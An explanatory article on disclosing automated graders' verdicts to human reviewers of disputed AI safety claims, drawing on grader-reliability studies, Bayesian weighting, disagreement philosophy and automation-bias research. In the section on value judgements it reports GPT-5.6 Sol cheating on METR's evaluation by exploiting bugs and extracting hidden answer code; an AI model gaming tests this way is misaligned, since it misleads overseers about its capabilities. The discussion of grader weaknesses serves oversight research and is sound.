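# Whether automated graders should disclose their verdicts to human reviewers

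## Automated graders, disputed safety claims and the ways to disclose a verdict

An automated grader is an AI system that scores or judges a claim, an answer or a document against stated criteria. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers and outside evaluators use them mainly to grade the output of other models, but a grader can also assess an argument. For example, it can read a company's case that its new model is safe and judge whether the case holds.

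People usually review that case as well, so somebody has to decide whether they see the grader's judgement and, if so, how much of it, when, and on which questions. When a question has a known answer, an organisation can settle this by testing each arrangement and counting the mistakes. Many questions about AI safety have no known answer. A disputed safety claim is a claim about an AI system's safety that informed people disagree on and no agreed test settles, so nobody can look up whether the grader was right.

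### What goes into a grader and what comes out

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building an automated grader. The simplest, which needs only a single prompt, did best. The prompt's grading instruction and its scale, with a description of each possible score, stay the same for a whole batch of work, while the question and the answer under review change from item to item. The model returns a score and can add an explanation. The paper uses "autograder" only for systems that place one item on a scale, and "LLM-as-a-judge" for systems that give a yes or no or pick the better of two answers. The term "automated grader" covers both.

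A grader of safety claims often has more to do, because nobody has collected the relevant material for it. It searches for evidence, reasons from it and reaches a verdict, or overall judgement, which may be a label such as "supported", a score or a probability. It may also give a confidence level, which helps only if the grader is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its judgements prove correct. For example, about seven in ten of the claims to which a well-calibrated grader gives a 70% probability turn out to be true.

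Automated graders appeal mainly because they save time and money. Expert human graders remain the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive, and older automatic methods that compare strings of words have trouble with correct answers in unexpected wording. In the RAND tests, a grader running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in some cases matched or beat people without subject expertise, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Few people were included in that comparison, with three administrative assistants marking school essays and three research assistants marking biology answers.

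Dev and colleagues also list known faults. Graders may favour their own output or longer answers, the order of the answers can sway them, and they do not always follow the rubric. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which an automated judge will not do if it cannot reliably operate the software. The same page cites OpenAI's experience with GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, on which the automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

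In tests of this kind, accuracy means agreement with people. Dev and colleagues treated the human scores as the truth, and combined them where several people had marked the same item. One of their four test sets, HarmBench, pairs harmful requests with replies from various models. Three people had marked each reply 0 for a refusal or 1 for compliance, and the RAND team added the marks to get a score from 0 to 3. A reply that split the markers therefore counted as a partial success, with a score of 1 or 2. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but reviewers of a disputed safety claim have to work through the disagreement between experts, and averaging the experts' opinions doesn't establish the right answer.

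A reviewer is a person who assesses the same claim as the grader and whose judgement informs the decision. The decision-maker is the person or body that acts on the reviews, such as by approving a release. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acted as a reviewer when it examined the section on AI research and development in the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, it considered the results of a survey on model use weak evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic remained the decision-maker and chose what to do about the models.

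The two roles need separate treatment because a verdict can reach the decision-maker twice, once directly and once through reviewers who have already read it. If a grader rejects a claim and three reviewers who saw the rejection agree, the decision-maker has four opinions that may provide little more evidence than one. How much the reviewers add depends on their independence, the degree to which each reviewer's errors are unrelated to those of the grader and the other reviewers.

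### A running example: novices and dangerous biology

Before releasing a model, a developer may claim that it gives novices no material help with dangerous biology. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from.

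The team's preregistered main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

In the same paper, however, the group with language models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), where it fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, that group was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in that chance to more than a doubling.

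Suppose two competent graders read this paper. Under the first grader's rubric, the claim stands unless the registered main outcome shows a significant increase, so its verdict is "supported". There is a good argument for that verdict, since researchers register outcomes in advance to stop anyone from looking for a favourable result afterwards. Under the second grader's rubric, the claim stands only if the evidence rules out a material increase. Its verdict is "not supported", because so few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both graders read the numbers correctly, but they differ on who bears the burden of proof, which a trial result can't settle.

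They could also apply the same burden of proof and still differ on what counts as "material". Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift, the usual term for such help. By a rough calculation, the chance that the true effect on a typical task exceeds 1.25-fold is about 63%, compared with about 41% for 1.5-fold and 13% for a doubling. This assumes that the estimate follows a log-normal curve, an approximation that comes within a percentage point of the paper's own 85.5% probability of any benefit. One grader may therefore report "probably material" and another "probably not" from the same curve because they use different thresholds.

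It also matters which model the claim concerns. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. But the models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so a released product might help a novice less than these did. A reviewer who sees only the word "supported" does not learn about either limitation.

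### The choices in disclosing a verdict

An automated grader can read far more than a human reviewer has time for, so its verdict can provide information that the reviewer may lack. But reviewers who see the verdict can end up adopting it in place of their own judgement, when they should use it to inform that judgement.

Deference means adopting the grader's verdict because the grader gave it, rather than because its reasons are convincing. A reviewer defers if she writes "not supported" because the screen showed "not supported", but not if she reads the second grader's point about the size of the trial, checks it and changes her mind. Over-reliance is following the grader when it is wrong, so that the reviewer does worse than she would have unaided, and under-reliance is failing to follow it when it is right. Identifying either requires knowing the right answer. An experimenter with an answer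 key can measure both directly, but without one for the biology claim, an observer can see only that a reviewer moved towards the grader, which might be learning or a mistake.

It is tempting to treat disclosure as a single question, show or hide. In practice it consists of at least four choices.

- What reviewers see. They might get nothing, or an evidence-only display, which shows the sources the grader found without its reasoning or verdict. They might get the reasoning too, or the bare verdict, or the verdict with a stated confidence.
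- When they see it. The verdict can arrive before they start or while they work. It can also come after they have recorded their own judgement, a procedure known as judging first.
- In which cases. An organisation can show the verdict every time, only when the grader is confident, only when grader and reviewer disagree, or in a random share of cases so that it can compare the results.
- To whom. The audience might be every reviewer, part of a panel, the decision-maker alone, the developer whose claim is under review, or the public.

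A safety board can combine these choices. In weighing the biology claim, it could send all its reviewers the trial paper that the grader found, collect their written views, and only then release the verdict, to the chair alone. Some combinations may not be possible in a field like biology. Dev and colleagues, for example, did not publish the rubrics for their two biology benchmarks because the rubrics contain sensitive material. A grader's evidence on a dangerous capability can also be too sensitive to share widely, in which case some audiences will get a verdict with little evidence to support it.

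### A public claim that rests on AI ratings

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No measured area had reached AL5. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company will publish the measures regularly to show outsiders how quickly AI is building its own next generation.

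*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how AI models rated the automation of Anthropic's internal AI research. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude researched how people carried out these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level. Anthropic's own models therefore produced both the evidence and the verdict in an index of Anthropic's research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the challenges include the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

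The headline figure also depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and the next level, "leads". More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, with roughly two-thirds at AL3 itself. If the rating model had placed a tenth of the AL3 work one level higher, the headline figure would have been about 32%. Whether a human "directs closely" or "supervises" is a matter of judgement, and so is how research is divided into tasks. Epoch AI describes its own taxonomy of AI research tasks as a "best first attempt" and invites corrections.

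From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic on a related question, how fast the company's models are improving. METR is a human reviewer, but its findings reached the public in one of the combinations above. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR said the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

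Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He added that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models.

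## How much weight a grader's verdict deserves

A grader's verdicts are useful to a reviewer to the extent that they separate true claims from false ones. If a grader rejects nearly everything, its rejection is weak evidence that a claim is false. An ideal reviewer would use Bayes' rule to decide how far to change their mind after seeing a verdict. Real reviewers often depart from this rule, but it gives a standard to judge them by.

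### The rule and a worked example

The rule works with odds. Even odds that a claim is false correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of three to one correspond to 75%. The reviewer starts from her prior odds, which she holds before she sees the verdict, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio to get her posterior odds:

posterior odds that the claim is false = prior odds × P(verdict | claim false, *K*) / P(verdict | claim true, *K*)

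Each P is the probability that the grader would return this verdict in that situation, and *K* stands for everything the reviewer already knows.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives novices no material help with dangerous biology. The grader labels this claim "unsupported", as it does 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones. The likelihood ratio is 8 to 3, so she should now put the probability that the claim is false at 8/11, or about 73%. A colleague who initially put that probability at 20% would multiply odds of 1 to 4 by the same ratio and arrive at 40%, so the two still disagree even though both have weighed the verdict correctly.

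The 73% figure is correct only if the reviewer had not already taken the grader's evidence into account. Suppose she has read the same trial paper, and its small numbers are part of why she is at even odds. She should then ask how often the grader rejects true claims with evidence this weak. That rate will be above 30%, because the weakness that makes her doubt a true claim also makes the grader more likely to reject it. If the rate is 50%, and the rate for false claims stays at 80%, the ratio falls to 8 to 5 and she should move only to 62%. If the two rates are equal, the verdict adds nothing to what she knows and she should stay at 50%.

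The weight a grader's verdict deserves depends on how much of the evidence the reviewer has already read, so an organisation could not display a fixed weight beside the verdict. A verdict of "unsupported" can justify a large change of mind in a reviewer who has read none of the evidence and no change in one who has read all of it.

### What breaks when the question is disputed

A tester gets the figures of 80% and 30% by counting the grader's hits and false alarms against an answer key, which a disputed safety claim lacks. An organisation can test the grader on claims that experts have settled and assume that its error rates will be the same on disputed ones, but the settled claims are probably easier.

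Uncertainty about a grader's error rates is a reason to give its verdict less weight. Suppose the reviewer is sure that the grader's detection rate is 80% but thinks its false-alarm rate could equally well be 30% or 80%. For a single verdict she should use the average false-alarm rate, 55%, so a flag takes her from even odds to 59%, rather than the 73% she would reach if she knew the rate was 30%.

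Developers often tune or test graders on labels from human judges, which creates a second problem if those judges all belong to one side of a dispute. High measured accuracy then means that the grader predicts that side's opinion well. For example, the labels might come from biosecurity specialists who are never reassured by a small trial. When the grader marks a disputed claim "unsupported", the reviewer learns what those specialists would probably think. If she already knew that, the verdict's likelihood ratio is close to 1, even if the grader matched 95% of the labels in testing.

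Value judgements in the criteria cause a different problem. The rule works only for claims that are either true or false, and "no material help" is neither until somebody sets a threshold. A measurement that looks purely technical can have the same problem.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in which it tried to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating.

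| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety case claims that the model's time horizon is under 40 hours, a full working week, a grader that accepts METR's standard estimate would return "supported", while one that counts the cheating as success would return "unsupported". The verdicts would differ even though both graders' descriptions of what happened in every run would be the same. Cheating is a failure for a customer who wants honest work, but the ability to find and use the exploit may be exactly what matters to someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions.

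METR did not consider any of the three figures robust and warned that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A reviewer who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know about METR's doubts or the other evidence it used.

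Finally, the grader, or the right to publish its verdict, may belong to someone with a stake in the answer, as with Anthropic's index of its own research. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows a milder form of this problem with a human evaluator. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

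A verdict deserves less weight when the developer can choose which results to publish, even if the grader is sound. The grader in the example returns "supported" for 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so this verdict would take a reviewer from 50% to 78% confidence that the claim is true. But the developer could run five versions of the prompt and publish only the most favourable result. If the runs erred independently, at least one would return "supported" for 99.8% of true claims and 67% of false ones, and the published verdict would justify only 60% confidence. Real runs share many of their errors, so the drop would be smaller, but a reviewer who doesn't know how many runs there were can't correct for it.

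### How reliable current graders are

Nobody can directly measure graders' error rates on disputed claims, so the evidence comes from work that people have already marked. That evidence can at least show how much a verdict depends on factors unrelated to the work.

One of these is the prompt. Dev and colleagues measured how far graders landed from the expert score on average, as a share of the scale. With the simple rubric, GPT-4.1 was off by about 4% on tasks in which an AI agent ordered DNA, 10% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, 12% on biology answers and 13% on school essays. Then they kept the model and the HarmBench replies the same and changed only the method:

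- When GPT-4.1 scored a weighted set of sub-criteria, the error rose to about 24%.
- With a rubric that a language model had rewritten to be more detailed, it was 44%.
- With a prompt that software had tuned on synthetic examples, it was 47%.

On HarmBench's scale from 0 to 3, that is the difference between missing by 0.3 points and missing by 1.4. The RAND team suspects that the extra detail added noise and that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Still, "a GPT-4.1 grader" could be good or nearly useless, and a reviewer can't tell which from the verdict.

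An average error also doesn't show whether a grader errs towards rejecting or accepting, and the likelihood ratio depends on that. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the direction of error for 12 language models, which scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. All 12 models ranked these essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, but they differed in severity. Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human mark and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the models' spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas the two trained human markers of each set differed by about 1%.

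How much weight a verdict deserves depends on how severe the grader is. A severe grader might return "unsupported" for 95% of false claims and 70% of true ones. If a reviewer initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, an "unsupported" verdict should raise her probability that it is false to only 58%, while the rarer "supported" verdict should raise her probability that it is true to 86%. A lenient grader's approvals, by contrast, carry little weight. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the grader rejects claims overall, which a correlation with human marks does not show.

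A grader's severity can also change when its model is updated. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, while an update to one of Amazon's models raised its marks by 125 points. All five version changes moved severity by more than chance would explain. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity shifts but agreement stays the same. An organisation that keeps checking agreement therefore has a chance of noticing.

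Sunkavalli also tested remedies. An organisation can correct a grader's severity by having people mark a sample of essays, then adjusting the grader's scores by their average difference from the human marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 essays cut this to 10%, though another 16% now passed when they should have failed. Running the same grader repeatedly and averaging the scores made them steadier but not more accurate.

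This remedy does not work for disputed safety claims, because it needs human marks that everyone accepts as the standard. Detecting a version change is easier, because both versions can score the same fixed set of items. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough for at least an 86% chance of catching four of the five shifts. A safety board could do the same with old safety cases and learn that the new grader is harsher, but not which version is right.

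The audit is a preprint by a single author. Its Portuguese marks come from practice platforms that do not document who did the marking, but the 219-point spread between the models does not depend on those marks. The models had to answer in at most 100 tokens (a few dozen words), which left little room for written reasoning. On the English essays, rewording the rubric changed which models were the harshest.

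Automated graders' marks can also cluster toward the middle of a scale. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks of 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Every model gave an essay with a human mark of 75 several points less, and one with a human mark of 50 several points more. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, told ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded it, that relying heavily on such models would produce homogenised grades and underestimate brilliance.

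OpRaise infers that AI is least accurate where accuracy matters most, at the boundaries between a first and an upper second (usually 70) and between a pass and a fail (usually 40), but it gives no separate accuracy figure for essays near them. The inference fits those two boundaries. It fits less well at 60, the usual line between an upper and a lower second, because the models and the human markers agreed on average somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s.

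Some of the bunching may come from the human marks. Some essays with very high marks were lucky with their marker, so a second marker would tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli checked for this effect, known as regression to the mean, by sorting English essays by one human marker's scores and comparing the models' scores with another marker's. The bunching remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last. OpRaise compared the models with a single official mark per essay, so it could not run the same check.

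If safety graders' scores also bunch toward the middle, it is hard to tell a lukewarm verdict on a very weak safety case from one on an average case. Asking the grader again won't help much. In the OpRaise tests, Claude and Gemini each repeated their own marks at least 98% of the time when they re-marked the same essays. The three models also agreed with each other more closely than with the human markers, so a second opinion from another model may repeat many of the same errors.

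*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update from November, comes closer to disputed questions than essay grading does, since essays at least have marks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models in one of METR's tasks scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, but it gives no figures. It also reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This is some reason for caution about assuming that a model's strength in coding or mathematics carries over to judging arguments.

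### When the grader disagrees with the reviewer

The rule treats the reviewer's prior odds as given. But if she has studied the evidence and thinks the claim is sound, a rejection from a good grader might mean that she misread something. Philosophers have debated this kind of disagreement since the mid-2000s, though mostly between two people.

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the best-known example. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, and neither has drunk more than the other. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends the same "equal weight" view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). The argument can also be applied to a reviewer and a grader.

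1. Before looking at this claim, the reviewer expected that if she and the grader disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right. In the philosophers' term, they are peers.
2. When she decides which of them has made the mistake, she may not rely on the reasoning that is in dispute.
3. Apart from that reasoning, nothing suggests that the grader rather than she has made the mistake.
4. She should therefore think it as likely that the grader is right as that she is.

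Most of the argument is about the ban on using the disputed reasoning, which Elga supports by considering what would happen without it. The reviewer could go through a hundred disagreements, count each one as the grader's error because it contradicted her, and conclude that she was the better judge. It would be absurd for her to reach that conclusion without checking a single answer.

Elga's version also covers graders that are more or less reliable than the reviewer. When the two disagree, the reviewer should give the grader the same chance of being right that she would have given it in advance, supposing they were going to disagree. Suppose she is right about 75% of yes-or-no questions, the grader is right about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the grader will be right three times out of four. The name "equal weight" is therefore slightly misleading, since the two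 opinions get equal weight only when the grader and the reviewer are equally reliable.

The first premise is harder to defend when a safety claim is disputed. Elga discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. If one of them sets all those questions aside, she has too little left to judge whether the other is her peer. Similarly, a reviewer may disagree with a grader about the burden of proof, the value of small trials and what counts as material help. She then has no neutral record for judging the grader's reliability, so the argument for splitting the difference doesn't apply.

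A problem with this reply is that it allows a reviewer to dismiss any grader or colleague by disagreeing with them about enough things, and she may most need correcting in those cases. A partial answer is to look for narrower questions that both sides accept as a test. They might disagree about the burden of proof but still agree that a grader has made a mistake if it misreads a confidence interval.

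Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) raises a different objection to equal weight. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. The reviewer reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and under equal weight both count as equally reasonable, although only the reviewer assessed the evidence properly. The problem is worse if both misread the evidence and say 80%. They then have no difference to split, and their two mistakes seem to have made 80% reasonable to believe.

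Kelly concludes that the reviewer should respond to her total evidence, which includes the trial data and the fact that a competent judge read the data differently. How much each should count depends on the case. If the data clearly point one way, a reviewer who has read them correctly may change her view only slightly. If many independent judges disagree with her, their opinions can outweigh her own reading.

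The obvious objection to Kelly's advice is that it seems to help only those who don't need it, since the reviewer who got it wrong also thinks she read the data correctly. Kelly can answer that this is true of good reasoning generally. Someone who reasons badly may not be able to tell, but she is still not in the same position as someone who reasons well. Christensen later argued in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that equal weight is only a rule for responding to a disagreement and does not guarantee that the opinions people started from were rational.

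For a reviewer of safety claims, the two views differ less than they might seem to. On both, an unexpected rejection is a reason to go back and look for a mistake. They differ on what she should do if she finds none and still disagrees with the grader. Kelly would let her keep her own judgment when the evidence is clear enough, but on most disputed safety claims it isn't.

### Letting the grader's judgement replace one's own

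So far the grader's opinion has been one reason for the reviewer to weigh alongside others. Linda Zagzebski argues in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that the fact that a real authority believes something should instead replace the listener's own reasons on the question, which she calls preemption. She adapts the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had applied it to political authority.

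The argument for always following the grader assumes that the reviewer, on reflection, thinks it is more likely than she is to be right about claims of this kind. If she keeps weighing her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule it, but when they disagree, the grader is right more often than she is. Weighing her own reasons would therefore lead to more mistakes than following the grader every time. With the figures above, she would be wrong in three out of four disagreements if she always overruled it.

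That arithmetic treats all disagreements alike. Suppose that in a tenth of cases the reviewer has confidential documents that the grader could not read, and that in those cases she is right 95% of the time and the grader 60%. When they disagree about one of these cases, she is right about 93% of the time. If she can recognise these cases, she will do better by overruling the grader in them and following it in the rest. Preemption is the best policy only if she can't tell when her judgement is better than the grader's.

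Jennifer Lackey objects to preemption in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) and *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). If an authority's view has replaced all of a person's own reasons, that person has no grounds for rejecting even an outrageous claim from the authority. She is also an easy target for an expert who abuses the position. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence, often very strong, alongside everything else a person knows.

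Defenders of preemption can reply that the authority's view replaces reasons about the question itself, but not reasons about whether to trust the authority. A reviewer can therefore conclude that a grader is broken if it rates an obviously dangerous model as safe. But she can only recognise that verdict as absurd by using what she knows about dangerous models, which she was supposed to have set aside. Lackey's worry seems especially strong when the grader belongs to the developer under review. It applies even without a predatory expert, if the company keeps whichever prompt gives the most favourable verdicts.

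Preemption also has a practical drawback in a review. Even if it gave the reviewer the most accurate belief, the decision-maker would only get the grader's verdict a second time.

### Recognising an expert, and whether an AI can be one

Both views assume that the reviewer can tell how good the grader is. Alvin Goldman addresses this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he considers how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use, and an automated grader does better on some than on others.

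The novice can look at the experts' arguments. She usually can't judge these directly, but she may notice who answers objections and who avoids them. This is a poor guide with language models, because they can write a fluent answer to almost any objection, even when defending a wrong conclusion. She can also consider what other experts say, along with the original experts' credentials or third-party assessments of them, and their interests and biases. Tests such as RAND's are a kind of third-party assessment, and anyone can ask who built the grader and who chose its labels.

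Goldman points out that a follower who believes whatever the guru believes adds no evidence by agreeing. The follower's agreement is equally probable whether the belief is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, however many followers there are. The same applies to a second grader that copies the first, or to a reviewer who defers to the grader.

Goldman puts most hope in the fifth kind of evidence, track records. A novice can use them even though she doesn't know the right answers, because some expert claims become checkable with time. A person who knows no astronomy can't assess the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. A safety grader could build a record in a similar way by forecasting, for example, whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within six months. The record would be useful, but a reviewer would learn more from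 it about the grader's forecasts than about its judgement on what counts as material help.

Philosophers have recently asked whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. The standard objection is that human authorities tell people what they believe, whereas an AI system has no beliefs and no intention to inform anyone. Rico Hauswald's 2025 paper *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* examines this objection and argues that artificial authorities are possible. On a broader understanding of what an authority does for people who know less, a system could be one without having a human mind.

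Others disagree. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that high accuracy is not enough to make an AI system an expert, because expertise takes understanding and intellectual abilities that they think AI systems lack. In their view, the system and a person who uses it well can at most form an expert together. Inkeri Koskinen argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can reasonably depend on results they can't check themselves because they can hold the colleagues who produced those results responsible. An AI system can't bear that responsibility, and its workings are too opaque for scientists to rely on it as they would on an ordinary instrument.

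None of this directly affects the likelihood ratio. A thermometer has no beliefs and nobody holds it responsible, but its readings deserve weight because somebody has checked it against known temperatures. The objections matter when no such check is possible. A reviewer who can't test a human expert's opinion can still question the expert, who has a reputation to lose if he misleads her. She has much less to go on with an automated grader's verdict on a disputed safety claim, so the safest course is to give it about as much weight as the reasons and evidence she can check for herself.

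## What reviewers do when they see a verdict

In experiments, people who see a verdict often give it too much or too little weight by the standard of Bayes' rule. Some adopt wrong answers they would have avoided on their own, while others gain almost nothing from a system more accurate than they are. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, because radiologists already work with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis, and researchers can compare the radiologists' readings with later test results or specialists' opinions.

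### Measuring a verdict's influence

A common measure of influence is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between her first judgement and the advice that a person covers when she revises:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a reviewer first estimates a 40% probability that the biology claim is false. The grader's estimate is 80%, and she revises hers to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the grader's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the grader and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

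In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight of advice, or how far people moved from their first forecast toward the advice, was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The researchers left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast. They also cut off values below 0 and above 1, which hides anyone who moved away from the advice or overshot it. Another method, which fits one set of weights to all the forecasts, gave the personal AI a weight of 0.55. Figures from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare.

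The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to move toward the verdict. A weight of 0.25 may be too low or too high, depending on how accurate the grader is. To find out whether disclosure helps, researchers compare people's accuracy with and without the verdict, separately for the cases where the grader was right and where it was wrong.

Suppose a panel reviews 100 claims with known answers, and the grader is right about 80 of them. Without seeing the grader's verdicts, the reviewers get 60 of those 80 right and 10 of the other 20. When they see the verdicts, they get 72 of the 80 right and 6 of the 20. Disclosure helps overall, since their total rises from 70 to 78. But the same panel shows both over-reliance, because it makes four more mistakes than before on the claims the grader got wrong, and under-reliance, because it still misses eight claims the grader got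 right.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number seen or stated earlier. A reviewer who sees a grader's 80% before forming her own view may settle on 70%, when she would have reached 40% by herself. If she writes down 40% first, her own number can become the anchor.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false alarm. For example, a reviewer might reject a sound safety case because the grader reported a flaw that isn't there. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a real problem because the machine didn't flag it.

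Anchoring and automation bias are hard for an observer to tell apart because both leave the final judgement near the suggestion. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tried to count them separately. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided and later with AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists got this altered advice without an explanation, the researchers found automation bias in 36.1% of cases and anchoring in 33.9%. These figures are rough because only six radiologists took part.

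An earlier experiment found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
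|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers did not compare these results with unaided readings, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

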